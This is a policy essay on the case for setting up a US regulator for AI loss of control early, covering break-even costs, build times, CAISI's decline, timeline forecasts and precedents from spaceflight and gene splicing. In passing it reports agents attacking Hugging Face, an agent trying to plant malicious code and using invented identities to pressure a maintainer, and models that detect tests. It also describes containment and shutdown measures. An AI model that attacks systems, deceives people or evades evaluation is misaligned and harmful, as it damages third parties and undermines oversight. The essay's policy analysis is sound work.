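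These replies help only if the unknowns have limits. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion passes, whatever the probabilities within that range. If the benefits could be anything from zero upward, as they could here, the method cannot settle the matter. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper problem that nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might go wrong, so any single *D* is partly a guess about events no one has thought of.

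### Which steps survive most assumptions?

The cheapest steps can be justified on much weaker assumptions. Suppose a named official with a response plan and a few staff costs $5 million a year and cuts the risk of a $100 billion disaster by only 1%. The spending breaks even if the chance of that disaster would otherwise be 0.5% a year.

Winter and Bullock would add incident reporting, whistleblower protections, model evaluations and better hiring. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all their recommendations, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he has a stake in the rules.

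They go too far in proposing that governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This repeats the argument from huge harms, so Sunstein's point about 20 catastrophes applies here too. The steps are persuasive because they are cheap, so their budget should stay small.

Some critics deny that these measures are cheap. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* favors rules for particular uses of AI and redress after harm occurs, which leaves little room for an office devoted to loss of control in general. Others worry that the office will grow, which the formula can include as an extra cost. If creating the $100 million office raises the chance of a wasteful $5 billion regime by 10 percentage points, its expected cost rises by $500 million a year and its break-even point rises from 1% to 6%.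 Under the same assumption, the break-even point for the $5 million official rises from 0.5% to about 50%.

Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given a new power may see problems that seem to call for it. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to prevent this, and they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. The extra cost counts against the office only if the office makes the wasteful regime more likely, and this summer's proposals for emergency orders did not need such an office. If naming an official raises the chance of that regime by one percentage point instead of 10, the official's break-even point is 5.5%, and it falls further if the official cuts risk by more than 1%.

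## How long a regulator takes to build

The break-even figures include an office's full effect from the day it is funded, but a new office takes time to become useful. This build time runs from the decision to designate a body to the day it can do its job. Supporters of early designation often claim that it takes years, and that a government that waits for a crisis will therefore face it without a working regulator.

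Whether a regulator's capacity has to exist before a crisis depends on how fast the crisis moves. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental failures, such as AI agents interacting too quickly for anyone to follow, the paper proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Engineers have to install these in advance. For an AI that deliberately resists, the paper proposes escalating steps that could end in shutting down networks or power. Officials would need to settle beforehand who may order each step.

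The paper's proposal concerns catastrophes and has not been tried. July's incident was slower. Hugging Face's reconstruction counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). That is enough time to hold a meeting but too little to hire staff. The institute had rehearsed a loss of control at a frontier developer in April and June 2025, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

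### From legal authority to the first penalty

A regulator with real powers needs legal authority, money, a leader, staff, access to information, its first rules and its first enforcement case. Some of these stages overlap. The table shows how many months three bodies took to reach some of them.

| Stage | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
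| Starting point | Statute, July 2010 | Announcement, April 2023 | Announcement, November 2023 |
| Money | At once, from the Federal Reserve | At once, £100 million | 4 months |
| Leader | 2 months for an organiser, 18 for a director | 2 months | 3 months |
| Access to companies' information | 12 months, by law | 6 months, by voluntary promises | 10 months, by signed agreements |
| First major output | 18 months, a rule on money transfers abroad | 13 months, published model tests | 13 months, published model tests |
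| First enforcement | 24 months | No such power | No such power |

Passing the law takes extra time. President Obama proposed the consumer bureau 13 months before he signed the statute that created it.

The bureau had advantages that an AI regulator might not have. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. It took over staff and duties from seven existing agencies, and the Federal Reserve had already proposed versions of its first rules. Even so, it did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013, 30 months after the statute became law, and lenders had another year to comply.

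Senate Republicans refused to confirm a director, and without one the bureau could not use its new powers to supervise payday lenders and other nonbank companies. Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this kind of delay because the Senate would not need to confirm its Under Secretary.

Hiring is slow but rarely takes years. The federal government aims to fill a vacancy within 80 days and has recently averaged about 100. A top secret clearance can add six months or more. An agency can recruit many people at once, so pay is probably a harder problem for an AI office than hiring time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year and believes senior researchers would need salaries above the usual federal ceiling.

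Even an established agency may not have access to the models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, was more than seven years old when Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected users in April 2026. IFP reports that weeks later the agency still could not use the model.

Large mergers of agencies take the longest. President Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its 22 component agencies, with about 170,000 employees, had joined it by the following March. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes before it was complete and warned that such transformations can take five to seven years. The department did not get a clean audit opinion on its accounts until 2013,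 and parts of its management were still on the high-risk list a decade later.

An office of 100 people would not have those problems. The comparison matters more for a Cabinet department like the one Senator Sanders wants, or for any plan to combine teams from Commerce, the NSA and Homeland Security.

### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to finish three sets of rules. According to Lori Trahan's office, these would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing and oversight of private assessors, and define when a company has changed a model or framework enough to trigger new duties.

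Estimates of how long federal rules take vary widely. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found an average of about four years for 16 rules, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO picked the rules at random, but from a few agencies that do not represent the whole government. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a much larger study by Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation. That study found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years, but averaged over four years when an agency first published an advance notice asking for ideas. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the figure for rules finished in 2015 at 3.4 years.

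The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes that rule-making is generally slow. It reports a median of 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, with 46.3% of rules taking less than a year from proposal to completion. It attributes rule-making's reputation for slowness to a few slow agencies.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure from different starting points. Cato measures from the published notice, by which time an agency has often spent months drafting. Public Citizen measures from when the agency first lists the rule among its plans, and GAO measures from when the work begins. A new AI office would also have to draft its rules, so the longer measures fit it better. Congress could shorten the work by writing more of the detail into the statute.

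Even by Cato's measure, 180 days is less than half the median. White House review and public comment alone could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Reviewers have up to 90 days for a significant proposed rule and another 90 for the final version, though they often finish early, and the public usually gets 60 days to comment.

Statutory deadlines may speed up rulemaking, but agencies often miss them. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration had met legislative requirements in half or less of its rulemaking efforts. GAO notes in a later study that agencies can, in certain circumstances, skip the proposal stage and publish a final rule directly. This faster route might let an AI office issue interim rules in six months, though a court could reject its reasons for skipping public comment.

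Six months therefore looks long enough to set up a reporting channel and perhaps to write the criteria on modified models. It is probably too short to license the assessors, since the office would have to write the rules, take applications and check each applicant for conflicts of interest. A delay in licensing would leave the largest developers with no licensed assessors to hire, and it is these assessors who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The emergency orders do not appear to depend on the three rules. The Secretary could issue one on the first day, but might have few staff who could defend it at a hearing a month later.

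### How CAISI lost capacity

The argument for starting early depends on the government keeping what it builds, and CAISI's record is a reason to doubt that it will. The center had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 2024 and published its first joint test with the British that November, so it was working about a year after it began.

The center's funding stayed small. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its yearly budget to roughly $15 million, by IFP's count. That would pay for about 43 technical staff at $350,000 each, with nothing left for other expenses. The think tank estimates that a minimal version of the center needs $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan needs $84 million. These are an advocate's estimates, but the center's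 $10 million allocation is also only about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Nobody in the administration seems to have argued that this was enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) set out a plan to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, about what the minimal version would cost.

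More money would not have fixed the turnover of directors. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed that person within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The news came out in the same week as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so the federal centre of expertise on frontier models had no permanent head when its expertise was needed. It still had none in November, when the director of NIST was filling in.

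A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News reported that by November the center had stopped, and that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

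Less than three years after it began, the center has lost leaders, experienced staff and some of its independence. It may still be testing even though it no longer publishes, and some people think that working closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

A statute would have made this harder but not impossible. The consumer bureau had a statute, its own funding and more than 13 years of experience when the Trump administration told its staff in early 2025 to stop nearly all work, and then tried to dismiss most of them. The capacity built by naming a regulator early therefore lasts only if later governments maintain it. Someone who expects that they won't has a reason to discount the benefits of starting now.

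### When government moved fast

Government can also do in months what normally takes years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 69 days to create the Transportation Security Administration and gave it one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The agency met the deadline, hiring more than 50,000 people for over 400 airports.

Much of what the Transportation Security Administration needed already existed. Airports had checkpoints, private companies already screened passengers, and the Federal Aviation Administration handed over its security staff and rules. A contractor did much of the recruiting, and the cost of its contract rose from about $100 million to over $700 million. The agency put screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and in 2003 it had to dismiss more than 1,000 of them after the checks. Trainers could teach bag screening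 in a few weeks, but nobody can yet teach a recruit to judge whether a frontier model is safe in that time.

The federal government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop COVID vaccines, on 15 May 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months later. The programme paid for trials and factories, and ordered doses before anybody knew whether they would work. It could move this quickly because scientists had spent years studying messenger RNA and earlier coronaviruses, drug companies could already run large trials, and Congress had passed the emergency authorisation law in 2004. Warp Speed shows how quickly money can put existing expertise to use, but the programme did not have to create a regulator, because the FDA was already more than a century old.

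The Super Intelligence Force was set up even faster. Trump announced it five days after the companies signed the Accord, and it held its first official meeting 11 days later. It hardly had to recruit anyone. Ruberry reported that, besides its leaders, its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. Gold noted that it gave its study of AI risk to an existing council of science advisers.

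So far the Force has convened people and set deadlines, which senior officials can do without technical staff. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The response to Claude Mythos in April was similar. The White House quickly set up a task force, and financial officials called in the heads of banks, but access to the model stayed uneven across agencies.

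These cases weaken the claim that capacity always takes years to build. A shock can produce legal authority, money and leaders within weeks. But all three efforts drew on expertise that someone had already paid for, and the government has less to draw on for AI loss of control: a small center with an acting head, the NSA's work on hacking ability, and private evaluators such as METR. Warp Speed's pace therefore supports funding a modest center of expertise now more than it supports having nothing ready.

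### Does early capacity go stale?

AI changes within months, so an inspector trained on this year's models may know little about next year's. Tests become too easy, or models learn to recognise them. A legal threshold can go out of date before it takes effect. If most of what an early office's staff learn will be useless by the time of a crisis, Congress might as well save the money, wait, and hire people who know the systems in use then.

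IFP claims that good tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for loss of control, where a test stops being informative once a model can detect that it is being tested. The think tank also expects the people who build the tests to move on to other work, which is more plausible because someone who has designed one test should be quicker at designing the next.

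The UK institute is some evidence for this. The models it examined in 2026 were far more capable than those in its first published tests, yet its staff still caught agents misbehaving unprompted. They recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the British report the most thorough of the summer's disclosures, which included reports from the companies.

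Supporters of early designation also reply that relationships, clearances and procedures last longer than technical knowledge. This is probably true of procedures, because a plan that specifies who calls the developer and who can cut off a data centre's network connection works much the same way for any model, and staff can practise it. Clearances last for years, but they help the regulator only while the employee stays.

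It is unclear how well a regulator's relationships with companies last. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the president and the center's name changed, and both companies were still describing joint work with the center in September 2025. But trust between an evaluator and a company's engineers is partly personal, so a center that keeps losing directors has to keep rebuilding it. A legal right of access would last longer than either the agreements or the trust.

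The objection therefore applies most strongly to spending heavily on specialised tests years before anyone needs them, and only weakly to writing and rehearsing a response plan.

### A realistic range

An official appointed by executive order, with a response plan and borrowed staff, could be ready in one to six months. The Force shows that the appointment itself takes days. The rest of the time would be spent writing the plan, arranging contacts and clearances, and running at least one exercise. A body that tests models by agreement takes about a year to build, judging by the British and American examples.

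An agency that makes binding rules, oversees audits and can defend an enforcement case in court would probably take two to four years to build after the statute is signed. The consumer bureau, which had unusually good funding and inherited staff, brought its first case in two years, and its main mortgage rules took effect after three and a half. The upper end of the estimate does not seem pessimistic, given GAO's average of four years for a single rule. A licensing agency would probably take closer to four years because it would also have to develop standards for approving a model, and nobody has agreed on any yet. Congress could shorten the wait by transferring CAISI's staff and writing the first requirements into the law, while a fight over the agency's leader or budget could push it past four years.

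## How beliefs about AI timelines shape the positions

If a regulator with binding powers takes two to four years to build, Congress would have to start well before the danger arrives. How soon it should start depends on timelines, meaning beliefs about when AI systems will reach a given level of capability or danger. Two people who read the same incident reports may want different things from Congress if one expects a serious loss of control in 2028 and the other expects it in 2060. But a shorter timeline does not always strengthen the case for an early regulator.

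### A timeline to what?

A forecast of "AGI by 2028" can refer to several different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often make together: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform society almost at once. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

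The AI Futures Project defines two of these milestones more precisely. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

A loss-of-control regulator would care most about a third date, when a model could leave its developer's computers, keep running elsewhere and avoid recapture. That date could come before the other two, since a model might need little more than strong hacking skills and a way to pay for servers. Better containment could delay it. Automated research matters to the regulator because fewer people would understand how a new model was trained, and models might improve faster than officials could write rules for them.

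### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shifted AI timeline estimates more than any other evidence this autumn. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of the old progress in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

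The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, but METR did not determine which.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

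Doubling the pace of progress may take much more than doubling each researcher's work, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the company uses it. Better research improves only efficiency, so efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

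The match gives the estimate some support, but the equal weights are an assumption, and people often overestimate how much a tool speeds them up. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* now thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training compute would not rule that out. If Tadepalli is right, part of the speed-up came from spending and may not compound the way better AI researchers would.

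Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, and no federal official had a duty to respond. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

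A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on 29 November. The two statements may be compatible. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help could be useful without changing the overall trend. AI's contribution may also have grown after the October report. Nobody can apply the same measure to both companies from their public statements, but an official with access to both could.

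### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group now infers an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's figures, but his version of the group's model had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4%.

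In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the scenarios that match METR's estimate.

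The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, or if Anthropic is unusual, several of the methods will be wrong together. The group also describes its analysis of why its earlier model failed as highly preliminary.

Others have changed their views too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security improve. Christiano was head of safety at the federal AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Of these forecasts, Christiano's comes closest to a date for loss of control itself.

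Tadepalli objects that METR studied the automation of AI research but not what would follow from it. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master everything else, because data from other fields can be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that point, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

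The objection is weaker for loss of control. A model that cannot replace a surgeon or a diplomat could still break out of a test environment, and the agents in July needed hacking skills rather than general expertise. But breaking into a company for a few days is far easier than evading everyone indefinitely, and we cannot infer from a forecast of automated research when a model could do the latter.

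Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Specialists in measuring AI's effect on research underestimated this year's speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

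This record is a reason to take short timelines seriously. It is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because a forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI will advance and still be right that people will keep control of it.

### Why forecasters disagreed about the risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could bring the two sides of the AI risk debate together. It ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute published in 2024, describes 22 participants in two groups: a concerned group of specialists in the field and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters.

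The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, neither group had moved far towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving this century, where "powerful" meant outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant way, whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

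One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would find several years without one somewhat reassuring. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

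This is a problem for anyone who wants Congress to wait until the evidence produces a consensus. The two sides helped choose the question, yet most of their disagreement would remain after it was answered. Congress could still use such a test as a trigger for naming a regulator.

The groups' forecasts were closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next 1,000 years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Because they think the danger is probably distant, they have a reason to build a regulator later.

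The study was small, and the researchers picked people who disagreed, so the numbers do not represent experts in general. It also came three years before the summer's incidents and did not cover whether Congress should create a regulator. Few surveys seem to measure both timelines and support for regulation in the same people, so it is hard to know how closely the two go together among voters or legislators.

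### What a two-year delay costs

The value of starting early depends on how soon a loss-of-control crisis is likely to come. Suppose the chance of a crisis is *h* every year and a regulator takes three years to build. If Congress designates the regulator now, the chance that a crisis comes before the regulator is ready is 1 − (1 − *h*)³. If Congress waits two years, that chance rises to 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵.

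The last column makes the same comparison for a response plan that takes six months to prepare.

| Yearly chance of a crisis | Crisis comes first if Congress acts now | Crisis comes first if it waits two years | Points gained by acting now | Points gained for a six-month response plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 18 | 32 |
| 63% | 95% | 99% | 4 | 52 |

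The bottom row corresponds to a continuous rate of one crisis a year. Because of rounding, the columns do not always subtract exactly.

For a regulator that takes three years to build, the gain from acting now peaks at about 19 percentage points. This happens when the yearly chance of a crisis is between 22% and 23%, which makes a crisis within three years slightly more likely than not. The gain is smaller at 1% a year because there will probably be time to build the regulator later, and at 63% because the crisis will probably come before the regulator is ready even if Congress starts today.

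Acting now makes a difference only if the first crisis comes in the fourth or fifth year, because neither version of the regulator would be ready before then and both would be ready afterwards. So people who expect a crisis in 2027 should see little value in a new agency that won't be ready until 2030, unless they also expect later crises. They have more reason to want a response plan, or emergency powers that an existing official could use at once.

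A constant *h* is unrealistic. The danger could rise sharply within two years if Lifland and colleagues are right about automated research, or fall if containment improves. If nearly all the danger fell in the fourth and fifth years, acting now could determine whether a regulator was in place in time. If it fell in the next two years, a regulator that takes three years to set up would be too late.

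The calculation also assumes that building the regulator would take just as long after a shock, although governments have sometimes moved much faster in an emergency. It leaves out anything Congress might learn by waiting, and it measures only whether the regulator exists in time. If the regulator would prevent one crisis in 10, the table's largest gain for the three-year version shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 1.8.

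### People whose positions do not follow their timelines

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both asked for a new federal agency. Altman, who thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within 10 years, wanted it to license the most capable models. Marcus, who had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. His worries about unreliable systems, misinformation and the power of a few companies did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

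Altman then changed position while still expecting rapid progress. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That May he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements. Politics and commercial interest may explain these changes better than timelines do.

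Expecting fast progress is also consistent with opposing a regulator. If AI will soon cure diseases and decide military competition, each month of delay does more harm than it would with a slower technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could, partly so that the United States would stay ahead of China. This position requires believing that the danger is small or that a regulator would not reduce it.

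Some people with the shortest timelines want something stronger than a regulator. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. At the other end of the range, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually but still support incident reporting and early warning systems.

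## Oversight bodies created before the harm

Many American regulators began after a crisis, but the federal government also set up bodies for private rockets, gene splicing and asteroid impacts before any of these had done serious harm in the country. These examples show fairly clearly that a government can organise itself around a harm nobody has demonstrated, which some opponents of an early regulator doubt. Other opponents think it can but shouldn't, and their objection is harder to answer because those bodies differed a great deal in their powers and results.

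### Private rockets

In 1982 a Texas company called Space Services made the first successful private launch in the United States. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it had to deal with 18 federal agencies and 22 statutes to do so. In February 1984 President Reagan issued an order, printed in the Federal Register as *Commercial Expendable Launch Vehicle Activities*, that made the Transportation Department the lead agency for "encouraging and facilitating" commercial launches. According to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, he chose that department partly because it had experience deregulating airlines and railways. Congress passed a licensing law that October, and the first licensed launch followed in March 1989.

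The launch licensing office was created before the harm, but more because companies wanted one permit in place of many than because anyone feared harm. Even so, Congress gave it the strongest type of power among the options, since a company may not launch without a licence. The industry still grew. MeriTalk's *Feds See Commercial Space Tech Industry Booming* reported that the office had licensed more than 800 commercial missions by August 2024. To limit delay, the law gives officials 180 days to decide on an application and requires them to tell Congress if they miss the deadline. But when the office was created, engineers already knew a good deal about how rockets fail and where the debris lands, and nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

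In 2004 Congress extended the office's responsibilities to the people on board, and in the same law barred it from making most rules for their safety. Companies must instead tell passengers in writing about the risks, and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The idea was to let a young industry learn before officials wrote rules for it. The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* allows an earlier rule only against a design feature or operating practice that has done one of two things on a licensed or permitted commercial human flight:

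- It resulted in a serious or fatal injury to crew, government astronauts or passengers.
- It contributed to an unplanned event, or a series of them, that posed a high risk of such an injury.

The rule must also describe the instance that justifies it. "Serious injury" is defined as in aviation accident reporting, where it covers most broken bones, so there is little room to argue about the term. A near miss can also count. Anyone who wants an emergency order against an AI model to cite something the model has already done could reuse much of this wording.

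#### The SpaceShipTwo crash

The trigger was met once in the law's first 20 years. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California. The copilot had unlocked a movable part of the tail at 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of 1.4, and the forces on that part pushed it open. The copilot died and the pilot suffered serious injuries.

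The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* blamed the company for not guarding against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. According to Air & Space Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error*, investigators also faulted the FAA because its technical staff did not know key elements of the vehicle and the agency had waived a requirement for the company to consider human error.

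The FAA could then have written a rule, but the law did not require it to, and it wrote none. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) notes that the crash investigators had not recommended new regulations either. Congress instead extended the bar twice within 13 months of the crash, and has now extended it eight times in all.

| Law passed | Date when the FAA may propose rules freely |
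|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

Congress has extended an eight-year pause on federal passenger safety rules to 23 years. In 2023 the FAA expected to need until about 2028 to finish a rule if Congress let the pause lapse. Congress has since barred the agency from proposing one until 2028, so passengers might not get federal safety rules until the 2030s.

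Two lessons carry over to AI. If a trigger permits a response but doesn't require one, there may be no response, even after a death. And an expiry date will do little to keep a loss-of-control office small if Congress keeps postponing it.

The safety record supports the pause more than this may suggest. By May 2025 companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted human missions without killing a passenger. The SpaceShipTwo crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of about 2.8%. That is far worse than an airline's rate, but the people on board had accepted the risk. The pause has never applied to rules protecting people on the ground, which the FAA still revises. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reported new proposals in November on flight aborts and reentry. Hugging Face was in a similar position to people on the ground, because it had not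 agreed to any risk before OpenAI's agents attacked it.

### Gene splicing

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is a closer match for AI, because scientists feared a harm they could describe but had never seen. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying a cancer virus's genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and 10 colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee. NIH did so that October, although nobody had fallen ill.

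Berg and others then held a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to work out safety principles, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned several kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

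The committee could only advise, but NIH could withdraw grants from institutions that broke the guidelines. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to make such rules binding on everyone, but none passed.

Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the feared danger was real. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-containment laboratory, exposed mice to them, and found that the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

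This is good evidence that officials can loosen early rules, but weaker evidence that the rules were necessary, since the danger they addressed turned out to be small. After the danger faded, the committee moved on to human gene therapy and reviewed proposed trials for decades. In 2019, NIH ended those reviews and gave the committee a new name and a wider subject. People who expect small offices to find new work can fairly cite this committee, although its new work was real and the old rules did get lighter.

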